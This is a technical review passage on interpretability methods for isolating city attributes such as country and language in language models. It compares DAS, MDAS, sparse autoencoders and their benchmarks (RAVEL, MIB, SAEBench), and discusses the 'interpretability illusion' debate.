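Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes at layer 7 to predict each attribute. On new cities, the probes identified the continent with 96% accuracy, the country with 78%, the timezone with 68% and the language with 60%, but latitude with only 18% and longitude with 13%. The probes treated each number as a separate category, so they may have missed a coordinate that varies smoothly along a direction. Even so, the DAS subspace for latitude changed the answer for new cities 63.2% of the time at layer 16.

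These results are compatible if the subspace carries information about the city's location that later layers use to compute both coordinates. Swapping the subspace would then change the longitude along with the latitude, whichever training pairs were used. A model that encodes roughly where a country lies could also derive both coordinates partly from the country. Huang and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

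The agreement between the five methods is limited evidence that the country and the language are entangled. The methods use different losses, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But all five replace coordinates along perpendicular directions, and in this experiment they did so in the same vectors of the same model. All five would fail if the model stored the country and the language in overlapping directions or in a curved arrangement. The pairs that did separate are more informative, because each success shows that suitable directions exist.

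### How separation improves across layers

Whether two attributes can be separated depends on the layer as well as the pair. Huang and colleagues tested the MDAS subspaces for a city's country at different layers, using new cities. In the early layers, the subspaces did not generalise to those cities and had low Cause scores. From layer 8 the Cause score was relatively high, but Isolation was only about 0.5. By layer 16, Isolation had risen to about 0.8, and the Disentangle score reached its highest value.

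The Disentangle score increased, and at layer 16 the swap still changed the country about two thirds of the time. If Isolation had improved only because the swap came too late to change any answer, Cause would have fallen as Isolation rose, and the score would have stayed at about 50%.

The improvement fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the early MLPs gradually add attributes to the vector at the last token of a name. In the first layers, the vector contains little more than the name. All the attributes follow from the name, so a swap can change the country only by replacing the city. Once the MLPs have added the country and the language, a swap can replace one without the other if the two are encoded in separable directions.

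Testing only layer 8 would have made the country look much harder to isolate than it is at layer 16, so a claim that two attributes are entangled has to specify a layer. But the published curve covers only the country, so the other attributes may separate at earlier layers, at later layers or not at all.

### Country, continent and language in newer models

*MIB* repeated the test in 2025 with two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It includes only three city attributes, and two of them are the difficult pair, country and language. Mueller and colleagues trained DAS on about 30,000 examples, with a subspace that filled an eighth of the residual stream. They tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better of the two at each layer. The table gives IIA in per cent as an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

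| Model and attribute | DAS | Masking | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 45 (56) |
| Llama, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 53 (62) |
| Llama, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 47 (53) |
| Llama, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 47 (57) |

A swap that does nothing scores about 50% here, so DAS isolated the continent fairly well in both models and the country only slightly. The averages include layers where no swap of these vectors could work, which pulls them towards 50%. The scores at the best layers are a better guide to how well the attributes can be isolated, though picking the highest of many scores slightly inflates the result for every method.

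The order of the attributes partly reflects the design of the test. In *RAVEL*, a country subspace that also always changes the language, but nothing else, still has a Disentangle score of 90%. In *MIB*, the language is one of two untargeted attributes. If the prompts about untargeted attributes are split evenly between the two, half of those answers would be wrong and the IIA would be 75%. The same entanglement lowers the score much more in *MIB*, so *MIB* is a stricter test of this pair.

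Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can be localised and disentangled, with weaker results for Llama. But the difference between the models is small. Their DAS averages are within one point for all three attributes, and their scores at the best layers differ by at most three points.

DAS isolated Gemma's country variable well at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt asked about an attribute. When the source prompt was a Wikipedia sentence, the scores followed a similar pattern but were generally lower, and the signal was clearest at the last token of the city's name in the middle layers. The full-vector swap scored about 50% or below at both tokens.

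The Wikipedia results are stronger evidence of how the model stores facts. When a source prompt asks a question, the vector at the last token may also contain the answer and the request that led to it. With a Wikipedia sentence, the vector contains only what the model normally encodes when it processes a city's name.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used the same benchmark. Two variants of DAS that add a non-linear function raised the best-layer score in Llama from 64% to 78% or 79% for the country and from 70% to 79% for the language. Some of the entanglement under ordinary DAS was therefore probably due to the method. The higher scores don't show that the model stores these attributes non-linearly, because one of the variants uses its non-linear step only during training and may just have found better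 directions. Arad and colleagues also caution that such flexible methods can find variables the model doesn't have.

The test set for cities has 1,000 examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between 65% for masking and 67% for DAS on the country attribute in Gemma is therefore within sampling error, but the gap of 14 or 15 points between DAS and its non-linear variants is much too large to be. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* presents a newer linear method that takes its training targets from the model's own answers instead of labelled pairs. On *MIB* as a whole, this method does about as well as supervised alignment, the approach DAS takes, when both have the same data and training budget.

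### Sorting cities by whether a swap works

An IIA of 64% could mean that a subspace works moderately well for all cities, or perfectly for some and never for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to distinguish these cases. It revives an idea from Geiger and colleagues (2020), who looked for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer.

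The procedure starts with inputs that the model answers correctly and a subspace that another method has found. The researchers swap the subspace between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and connect the pair if both swaps give the answer that the causal model predicts. A search then starts from the inputs with the most connections and builds the largest group it can find in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. It removes this group, called a "bucket", and repeats the search on the remaining inputs, up to a chosen number of buckets. Finally, the researchers train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

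In one example, a version of Gemma reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then has to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of pairs were connected overall. The hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between.

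Li and colleagues then applied the procedure to the language of cities in Llama-3.1 8B. They used MDAS at layer 14 to find a subspace that, when swapped, changes the language and preserves the other five attributes. They sampled training pairs for language five times as often as pairs for the other attributes, to make the swap change the language more reliably.

On held-out cities, MDAS reached an IIA of only 14.3% for language, and about 10% of pairs were connected. The procedure found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a third group in which swaps rarely worked. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS had isolated language only by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

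The results support a simpler explanation: the swap had almost no effect on the language. San Francisco and London are both English-speaking, so the expected answer is English whether or not a language swap works. Paris and Berlin are equally uninformative for a continent swap, since both are in Europe. A swap with no effect would connect only cities with the same language, and it would connect every such pair. English and Spanish would form the first two buckets because they are the most common languages in the data, and the remaining cities would have few connections.

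On this reading, neither the 98% within each bucket nor the classifier shows that the subspace represents English or Spanish. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder to predict a new city's bucket with 90% accuracy, but it only had to detect the city's language somewhere in the full vector. Li and colleagues do not compare their buckets with the buckets that a swap that does nothing would produce. Counting only pairs of cities with different languages would settle the question.

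The 5:1 sampling also makes their explanation less convincing. If the demand for isolation had suppressed the language, giving the language prompts more weight should have counteracted that suppression. A poorly chosen layer, or a subspace that overfitted the training cities, could produce the same failure.

Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama2-7B. With familiar cities in new prompts, the MDAS subspace for a city's language scored 90.3% on Isolation but only 20.0% on Cause. Ordinary DAS, which has no isolation loss, scored 54.0% on Cause in the same test, so the isolation loss may well have made the swap less effective there. But with new cities in familiar prompts, MDAS changed the language 51.7% of the time.

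The *MIB* result for Llama-3.1 8B is the more direct comparison because it uses the same model. DAS reached 70% for the language at its best layer. Since half of the test prompts ask about the language and half about other attributes, the swap must have given the expected language at least 40% of the time, even if it never disturbed another answer. Mueller and colleagues had an easier task, because they had only two other attributes to preserve and could also swap at the end of the prompt. Their result still makes it unlikely that the 14.3% reflects how well Llama's language attribute can be separated.

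## Whether sparse autoencoders separate attributes without labels

DAS learns its subspaces from labelled swaps, so flawed training pairs can produce a flawed subspace, as happened with the carry in two-digit addition. Sparse autoencoders may avoid this problem because they train on hidden vectors alone, without attribute labels or swaps. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a hidden vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary.

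Ideally, such a dictionary would give each attribute its own features, some for continents and others for countries or languages. The features would reflect regularities in the model's vectors, not a researcher's choice of cities. Two researchers with different test pairs would therefore start from the same dictionary, and neither could create entanglement by choosing training pairs badly. The dictionary might also contain attributes nobody had thought to look for, such as a city's currency.

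### A dictionary learned from hidden vectors

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, give the basic design. An encoder turns the hidden vector into features, a decoder turns the features back into a vector, and training adjusts both to reduce a loss:

features = ReLU(W_E · hidden vector + b_E)

reconstruction = W_D · features + b_D

loss = squared distance between hidden vector and reconstruction + λ · sum of the features

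Each row of W_E determines which vectors activate a feature. The corresponding column of W_D has length 1 and is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and λ sets the penalty on feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any one token. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features for Gemma-2 2B, whose hidden vectors have 2,304 numbers.

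The directions in a dictionary don't have to be at right angles, which in principle gives autoencoders an advantage over DAS. The earlier model had overlapping encodings, (1, 0) for the continent and (0.5, 0.87) for the language, and a swap along the continent direction moved the continent only halfway. A dictionary that recovered both encodings could change the continent from −1 to +1 and keep the language at +1. The result would be (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87), the same vector the model forms for those values.

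However, the sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to merge attributes when one entails another. Suppose a model represents "in Asia" as (1, 0) and "in Japan" as (0, 1), so that Tokyo is (1, 1). Separate Asia and Japan features, each with value 1, reconstruct Tokyo with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) and value 1.41 reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a Japan feature that also encodes being in Asia, alongside an Asia feature that is active for other Asian cities but not for Tokyo.

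Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption, giving the example of a pig feature that encodes part of what a mammal feature would otherwise encode. In the Tokyo example, copying the Japan feature into Paris would change both the country and the continent, although the model stores the two in perpendicular directions. This spurious entanglement would arise without any labelled pairs. Doing without the researcher's pairs removes one source of spurious entanglement, but the text that the autoencoder learns from still contains the correlations among real cities.

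### Copying features from Tokyo to Paris

To test an autoencoder with the prompts about Paris and Tokyo, the experimenter encodes the hidden vectors at the last tokens of both names. A mask m, with a 1 or a 0 for each feature, marks the features to copy. The decoder then produces the new vector for Paris:

h_new = W_D[(1 − m) ∘ f_base + m ∘ f_source] + b_D

Here f_base and f_source are the two lists of features, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The model continues from h_new, and the experimenter scores its answers for Cause and Isolation as usual.

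Even if the mask copies nothing, h_new is only the autoencoder's reconstruction of Paris. Whatever the reconstruction misses is lost, and the model may need it to answer. The procedure that Karvonen and colleagues describe puts the decoded vector straight back into the residual stream, so this error becomes part of the test. The alternative is to add the base's error back:

h_new = h_base + W_D[m ∘ (f_source − f_base)]

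With this version, an empty mask leaves the model unchanged. But the restored error comes from Paris, and the swap can't replace any continent information the error may contain.

Someone also has to choose which features to swap, because the dictionary has no labels. Experimenters usually learn this choice, called a mask, from labelled swaps. Each feature gets a number between 0 and 1, gradient descent adjusts these numbers until the swaps produce the expected answers, and the experimenter then rounds them to 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues mask individual vector entries in the same way.

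The last step, training the mask, therefore still uses labels. If the continent and country change together in every training pair, the mask can select country features for the continent. A good score depends on both the dictionary and the mask, and the test can't show how much each contributed unless the same mask training is also tried on other coordinates.

### Early results on Llama2-7B and GPT-2 small

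In 2024 Huang and colleagues included a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features in their comparison on Llama2-7B. For each type of entity, they trained it on vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned an entity in the training set. If each sentence supplied one vector, it had only about six training vectors per feature. To choose which features to swap, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features and selected those with enough weight, rather than learning a mask from swaps.

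The Disentangle score was 48.6% for new entities and 46.8% for new contexts. This was better than the full-vector swap, at about 40%, but slightly worse than no swap, at about 50%.

The dictionary is only one possible reason for the failure. A classifier selects features that predict an attribute, but the model may not use those features. Huang and colleagues also warn that an autoencoder becomes less faithful to the model as its reconstruction error grows, a problem the other methods in their comparison don't have.

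Chaudhary and Geiger dealt with the selection problem later that year in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024). They trained masks on four publicly available autoencoders to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. For comparison, they also trained masks on the entries of the hidden vector and used DAS to learn subspaces. The autoencoders struggled to match the hidden vector entries, and none came close to DAS.

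Better selection was therefore not enough to separate country from continent. This pair is hard for a dictionary to separate because country entails continent, and absorption is most likely when one attribute entails another. But DAS separated the same pair better in the same model, so the attributes were more separable than the autoencoder results suggested.

### Larger comparisons in 2025

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and ran eight tests on them, including *RAVEL*. The best design was the Matryoshka autoencoder, in which a small group of features has to reconstruct the vector by itself, then a larger group that includes the small one, and so on. This should discourage absorption, because a small group has room for a feature for Asia but not for a separate feature for each Asian country.

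Matryoshka autoencoders did best with 40 to 200 active features per token, the range researchers normally use, but *RAVEL* scores were higher still with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on active features forces several concepts into one feature, which the calculation for Tokyo also implies. Dictionaries with fewer active features are often easier for people to read, so the setting that separates attributes best is often not the most readable.

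*MIB* tests more directly whether the dictionary helps. Mueller and colleagues used public autoencoders for Gemma and Llama and trained masks on three kinds of coordinates: autoencoder features, principal components and the plain entries of the vector. They used the same models, labelled pairs and method of choosing coordinates for each kind. Autoencoder features did no better than plain entries. This conclusion is for the whole benchmark, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and isn't specific to the attributes of cities. It agrees with the result for GPT-2 small.

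These studies can't be combined into one ranking because their setups differ. Later work with SAEBench reports Disentangle scores of around 0.7 for trained autoencoders, which is well above the earlier 48.6% and close to the 73.4% that MDAS reached for cities, but it uses Gemma-2 2B, learned masks, and a different selection of entities and prompts. The 48.6% comes from Llama2-7B with features chosen by a classifier, and it is averaged over five types of entity, including verbs, on which no method did well. *MIB* reports IIA on its own balanced pairs, which weights errors differently from both. Comparing methods is informative only if the coordinates change and everything else stays fixed.

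### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026) asked whether an autoencoder with good scores has necessarily found a model's real features. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 active features out of 3,200. The autoencoders were set to the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once.

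When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active features and came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, sets a strict limit for every vector and recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

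An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct vectors well with the wrong dictionary. If this carries over to language models, features for common values such as "Europe" would be more reliable than those for rarely mentioned countries. But the artificial features were independent, so the experiment doesn't cover attributes that entail each other.

For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped autoencoders:

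- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.

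They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Each had 73,728 features, with about 160 active per token in the main comparison. The editing score is SAEBench's version of the Disentangle score, and the table shows the results for BatchTopK:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
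| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The paper's headline comparison is between the soft-frozen autoencoder, which scored 0.73, and the fully trained one, which scored 0.72. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. The difference between them has a standard error of almost 0.04, so either autoencoder could be modestly better.

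The version with a completely random, frozen encoder scored 8 points below the trained autoencoder, and the version with a completely random decoder scored 16 points below it. Korznikov and colleagues found both gaps statistically significant. Learning helps with editing, but much of it seems unnecessary. Making no swap would score about 0.5, and the version with the frozen encoder still achieved almost two thirds of the trained autoencoder's gain over that baseline.

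### How nearly random directions can edit an attribute

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, for any given direction in the model, the probability that even one of the 73,728 soft-frozen features could match it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If the model stores "in Asia" along one direction, the soft-frozen dictionary has no feature for it, yet that dictionary scores as well on editing as the trained one.

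Features can do together what none of them can do alone. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can be written as

direction = 0.8 · random part + 0.6 · learned part

where both parts have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose ten features have the same learned part, which points towards Asia, but unrelated random parts. When all ten are active with value 1, their learned parts add up to a length of 10 × 0.6 = 6. Their random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.8 × √10 = 2.5. The sum has a cosine of 6/√(6² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.92 with the direction for Asia, although each feature on its own has only 0.6.

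With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part has a length of 0.31, and it takes about 50 features to reach the same 0.92. A swap between Paris and Tokyo can include that many, since up to 320 features can differ if about 160 are active for each city.

The soft-frozen decoder is therefore a poor substitute for a random dictionary, because training can still determine what groups of its features represent. But it is strong evidence that a score of 0.72 does not prove that single features correspond to single attributes. Korznikov and colleagues also consider whether autoencoders might represent concepts with groups of features. They respond that researchers normally label and change features one at a time, and that trained autoencoders had only a small advantage when a classifier could use five features at once. Five may be too few to test this, since the calculation above needs ten or more.

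The result gives more reason to doubt the test than to doubt autoencoders. The mask learns from labelled swaps and can choose among 73,728 directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A high score shows that this search can combine the dictionary's directions into a useful change, which is possible even if the dictionary has not separated the attributes. To test whether autoencoders separate attributes without labels, one could limit the mask to a few features per attribute, or choose the features without using swaps.

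Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each measure.

Their results elsewhere add little about attributes. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, between 0.48 and 0.53. Trained and random autoencoders score about the same at both layers because neither does much better than making no swap. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, layer 19 may be too late for a swap at a city's name to change the city's attributes.

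### Whether the score is repeatable

A test that gives credit to the wrong thing can still give consistent results. In May 2026 Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the tests in SAEBench by repeating them on the same autoencoder and by tracking autoencoders during training. For *RAVEL*, five repetitions on a public autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B gave these scores:

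| Score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 |
| Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 |
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 |

The Disentangle score varies far less across runs than the two scores it averages. If Cause and Isolation varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The observed standard deviation is 0.001, so whenever one score rose, the other fell by almost the same amount. The tradeoff evidently differs between runs, with some masks changing the target attribute more often and others leaving the remaining attributes unchanged more often.

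Chanin estimates that if two autoencoders are each tested once, a difference of 0.004 on Disentangle is enough to be reliable, but a difference on Cause must reach 0.075. Chanin recommends reporting Disentangle and avoiding Cause and Isolation. That is sensible for ranking autoencoders, but averaging Cause and Isolation separately over repeated tests would keep information that is lost in a single score.

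Chanin's appendix describes the metric incorrectly. It defines Cause by the effect of ablating features, whereas Huang and colleagues copy features from another entity. It also swaps two names, using "disentangle" for the score for leaving the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" for the combination of that score with Cause. The mistake seems to be confined to the description, because Chanin's numbers follow the original definition, with a disentangle score of 0.706 exactly halfway between the other two scores, 0.676 and 0.736.

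The Disentangle score also improved steadily as autoencoders trained, and it could distinguish four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting. Only seven of the 34 measures that Chanin examined could do that. The variant with the best Cause score was different in each of three training runs.

Chanin could not check whether a higher *RAVEL* score means a better dictionary. Artificial data with known features allowed this check for some other tests, but *RAVEL* needs a language model that answers questions about cities. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would also pass the checks on whether a score is noisy and whether it can tell autoencoders apart.

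The other SAEBench tests of separation are no substitute for *RAVEL*. An autoencoder can pass *RAVEL* by having a few features changed, even when the attribute is spread over many more, so Karvonen and colleagues designed two tests that set features to zero. Chanin found that scores on both could get worse as an autoencoder trained. On the artificial data, one of the two tests ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

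### What a very low score means

Chanin also tested two deliberately broken autoencoders. One kept its encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled among the features, and the other had random weights and the normal number of active features. Both scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the intact autoencoder.

The two experiments impaired the autoencoders differently, so this result need not contradict the scores of 0.56 and 0.64 for frozen random parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained the rest of each autoencoder to compensate for the random part, so it could still reconstruct some of the vector. Chanin's broken autoencoders had no such training. The score of 0.29 is also far below the 0.5 for making no swap, so the decoded vector must have caused the model to get some answers wrong that it would otherwise have gotten right.

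Korznikov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also tried random encoders matched to the statistics of the model's vectors. One design explained 11% of the variance and scored 0.40, and another explained none and scored 0.42. The versions that explained 43% to 61% scored 0.55 to 0.64, and those that explained at least 79% scored 0.72 to 0.74.

The editing score therefore depends partly on how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the original vector, so an autoencoder could improve its score without separating attributes any better. Adding the reconstruction error back would largely remove this effect, since an empty mask would then score about 0.5 for every dictionary.

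### Higher scores on whitened vectors

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) reports the highest scores so far. Its method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It starts from an estimate of which features are present and revises it over ten steps, in which features with overlapping directions compete to account for the same part of the vector.

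Suppose the dictionary has directions (1, 0) for a continent and (0.5, 0.87) for a language, and only the continent is present. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.5 with the language direction, which looks like weak evidence for the language. Once the continent feature accounts for the vector, BeFOND subtracts that 0.5 and the evidence disappears. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when features overlap and the data are noisy, an encoder that reads each feature from a single fixed direction, as the encoders in most standard autoencoders do, can't calculate the exact probability that a feature is present.

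They trained BeFOND and several other methods on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They first whitened the vectors, which means transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. With 524,288 features, the results were:

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |

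Public autoencoders trained on 8 billion unwhitened tokens scored 0.756 at the same size. BeFOND scores about eight points higher than BatchTopK on both Cause and Isolation, so its advantage doesn't come from trading one for the other. The difference is also much larger than the variation between training runs, which was 0.001 for BeFOND and 0.004 for BatchTopK. Both methods used whitened vectors, so whitening can't explain the difference.

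The design of a dictionary can therefore substantially affect how well a learned mask edits attributes. The earlier failures came from older designs, so they are weaker evidence about what unsupervised dictionaries can do. BeFOND also improved with size, from 0.786 with 16,384 features to 0.827 with 524,288, although a larger dictionary gives the mask more directions to choose from.

It is less clear that BeFOND gives each attribute its own features. SAEBench still uses labelled swaps to select the features, and Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.78, not far below BeFOND's 0.827, with a soft-frozen decoder, which keeps its directions close to their random starting points. Their decoder used about 320 active features. Their dictionary was one seventh the size of BeFOND's and used unwhitened vectors, so the difference in scores could have several causes. Training BeFOND with a soft-frozen decoder,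 at the same size and on the same whitened vectors, would show how much of its score depends on the directions it learns.

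## Whether a successful swap describes the model or the search method

A mask trained on labelled swaps can edit attributes well even when the dictionary's directions are close to random. Supervised methods such as DAS raise the same concern because they search for whatever change produces the predicted answer, and may find one that the model never makes on ordinary inputs. Since 2023 researchers have described several ways this can happen, but disagree about how much each matters.

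### Waking an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, start from what a direction needs for a swap along it to change the answer. Its coordinate must differ between the base and the source, and later layers must respond to it. Normally one would expect a direction with both properties to carry the variable. But a direction can also get the two properties from two unrelated places:

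- A disconnected direction varies with the variable, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
- A dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has almost the same value on every ordinary input.

A direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant directions has both properties. Its disconnected component makes the coordinate along it differ between the two prompts, so swapping that coordinate also moves the vector along the dormant component.

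Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

hidden vector = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number

The first number in the hidden vector is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5, so their hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The halfway direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two vectors differ by 2.83 along this direction, so the swap adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0) to the base vector.

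| Part swapped | New hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Part along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the halfway direction always changes the output to the source's number, so its IIA is 100%, the same as for swapping the third number. But after the halfway swap, the third number still has the base's value. The output changes because the second number, which is 0 on every real input, has become 2.

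The same thing can happen in a language model. Given a text that says Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

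Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to look for the position signal among that MLP's 3,072 neurons. The MLP combines its neurons into only 768 output numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. One can therefore split any direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and repeat the swap with the remainder alone.

They did the same for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Every part of the residual stream is connected to some later component, so they instead removed the part that three of the name-copying heads don't read. The table shows the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the correct name that each swap removed, and the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the other name. A value above 100% on the first measure means that the model on average came to prefer the other name.

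| Part swapped | MLP, preference removed | MLP, answers switched | Residual stream, preference removed | Residual stream, answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Full vector | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the MLP, removing a part that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the swap's effect, and swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects.

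Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The search can therefore find an effective direction without using anything the MLP has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

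### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about distributed representations.

Wu and colleagues first object that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. In the small network, the third number is the obvious carrier of x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x = 5 as before, they calculate that swapping along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so most of the effect is lost.

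This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Stretching it to length 1, as the original code does, eliminates the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. The stretched remainder is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and swapping along it gives the hidden vector (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5.

The example still supports part of their objection. The network has a single output, so only one line in the hidden space affects it, and the remainders of both directions lie on that line. Both remainders fail the test at their reduced lengths, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6, and both pass at length 1, so the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the labels are artificial there, because a different choice of axes reverses the roles. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so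 different directions can have different remainders, and the test is more informative.

The second objection is that the effect is too small. Wu and colleagues read an IIA of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also criticise the measure of preference, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often carry the same signal and that three components with an effect of this size would change the answer.

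The two groups agree on the measurements. In their own experiment, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. A researcher who judged the MLP by IIA would have concluded that it did not contain the position signal, which is what Makelov and colleagues believe.

In a second experiment, on facts, IIA was not a similar warning sign. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL for each pair of facts, for example to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These swaps often succeeded, but they had no effect once the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on a single pair only has to return the source's answer, and that many directions could do this. They ask for training on many examples and testing on others. This is a strong objection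 to the experiment on facts, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used a separate test set.

Isolation tests don't reliably expose an inactive pathway. If the pathway changes only the targeted answer, the other answers stay intact and the swap gets a perfect score. Randomising the untargeted attributes doesn't expose the pathway either, because the disconnected direction varies with the targeted attribute. Tests on new entities are also inconclusive, as the results on new names show.

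The random MLP weights are a better control, since an equally good result without any learned weights can't be evidence of what the MLP learned. Another safeguard is to swap only in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because every earlier contribution to a token's vector has to pass through it. The city attribute swaps by Huang and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues are already in the residual stream, so they are less exposed to the problem than swaps inside an MLP.

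### HyperDAS and the freedom to choose a location

DAS and MDAS search for a subspace at a token the researcher has chosen. HyperDAS, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, also searches for the token. It trains a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" as input and has access to the hidden vectors the language model computes for the base and source prompts. This second network selects the source token to copy from, the base token to copy into, and the subspace to copy.

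The subspace can differ from one pair of prompts to the next. HyperDAS learns one set of directions, as DAS does, and then reflects them with a matrix

H = I − 2vvᵀ / (vᵀv)

where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector that the second network produces for the pair. A reflection keeps the directions perpendicular and at length 1. In practice, the vectors for the same attribute form clusters. Those for latitude and longitude are very similar, which fits the difficulty that Huang and colleagues had in separating these two attributes.

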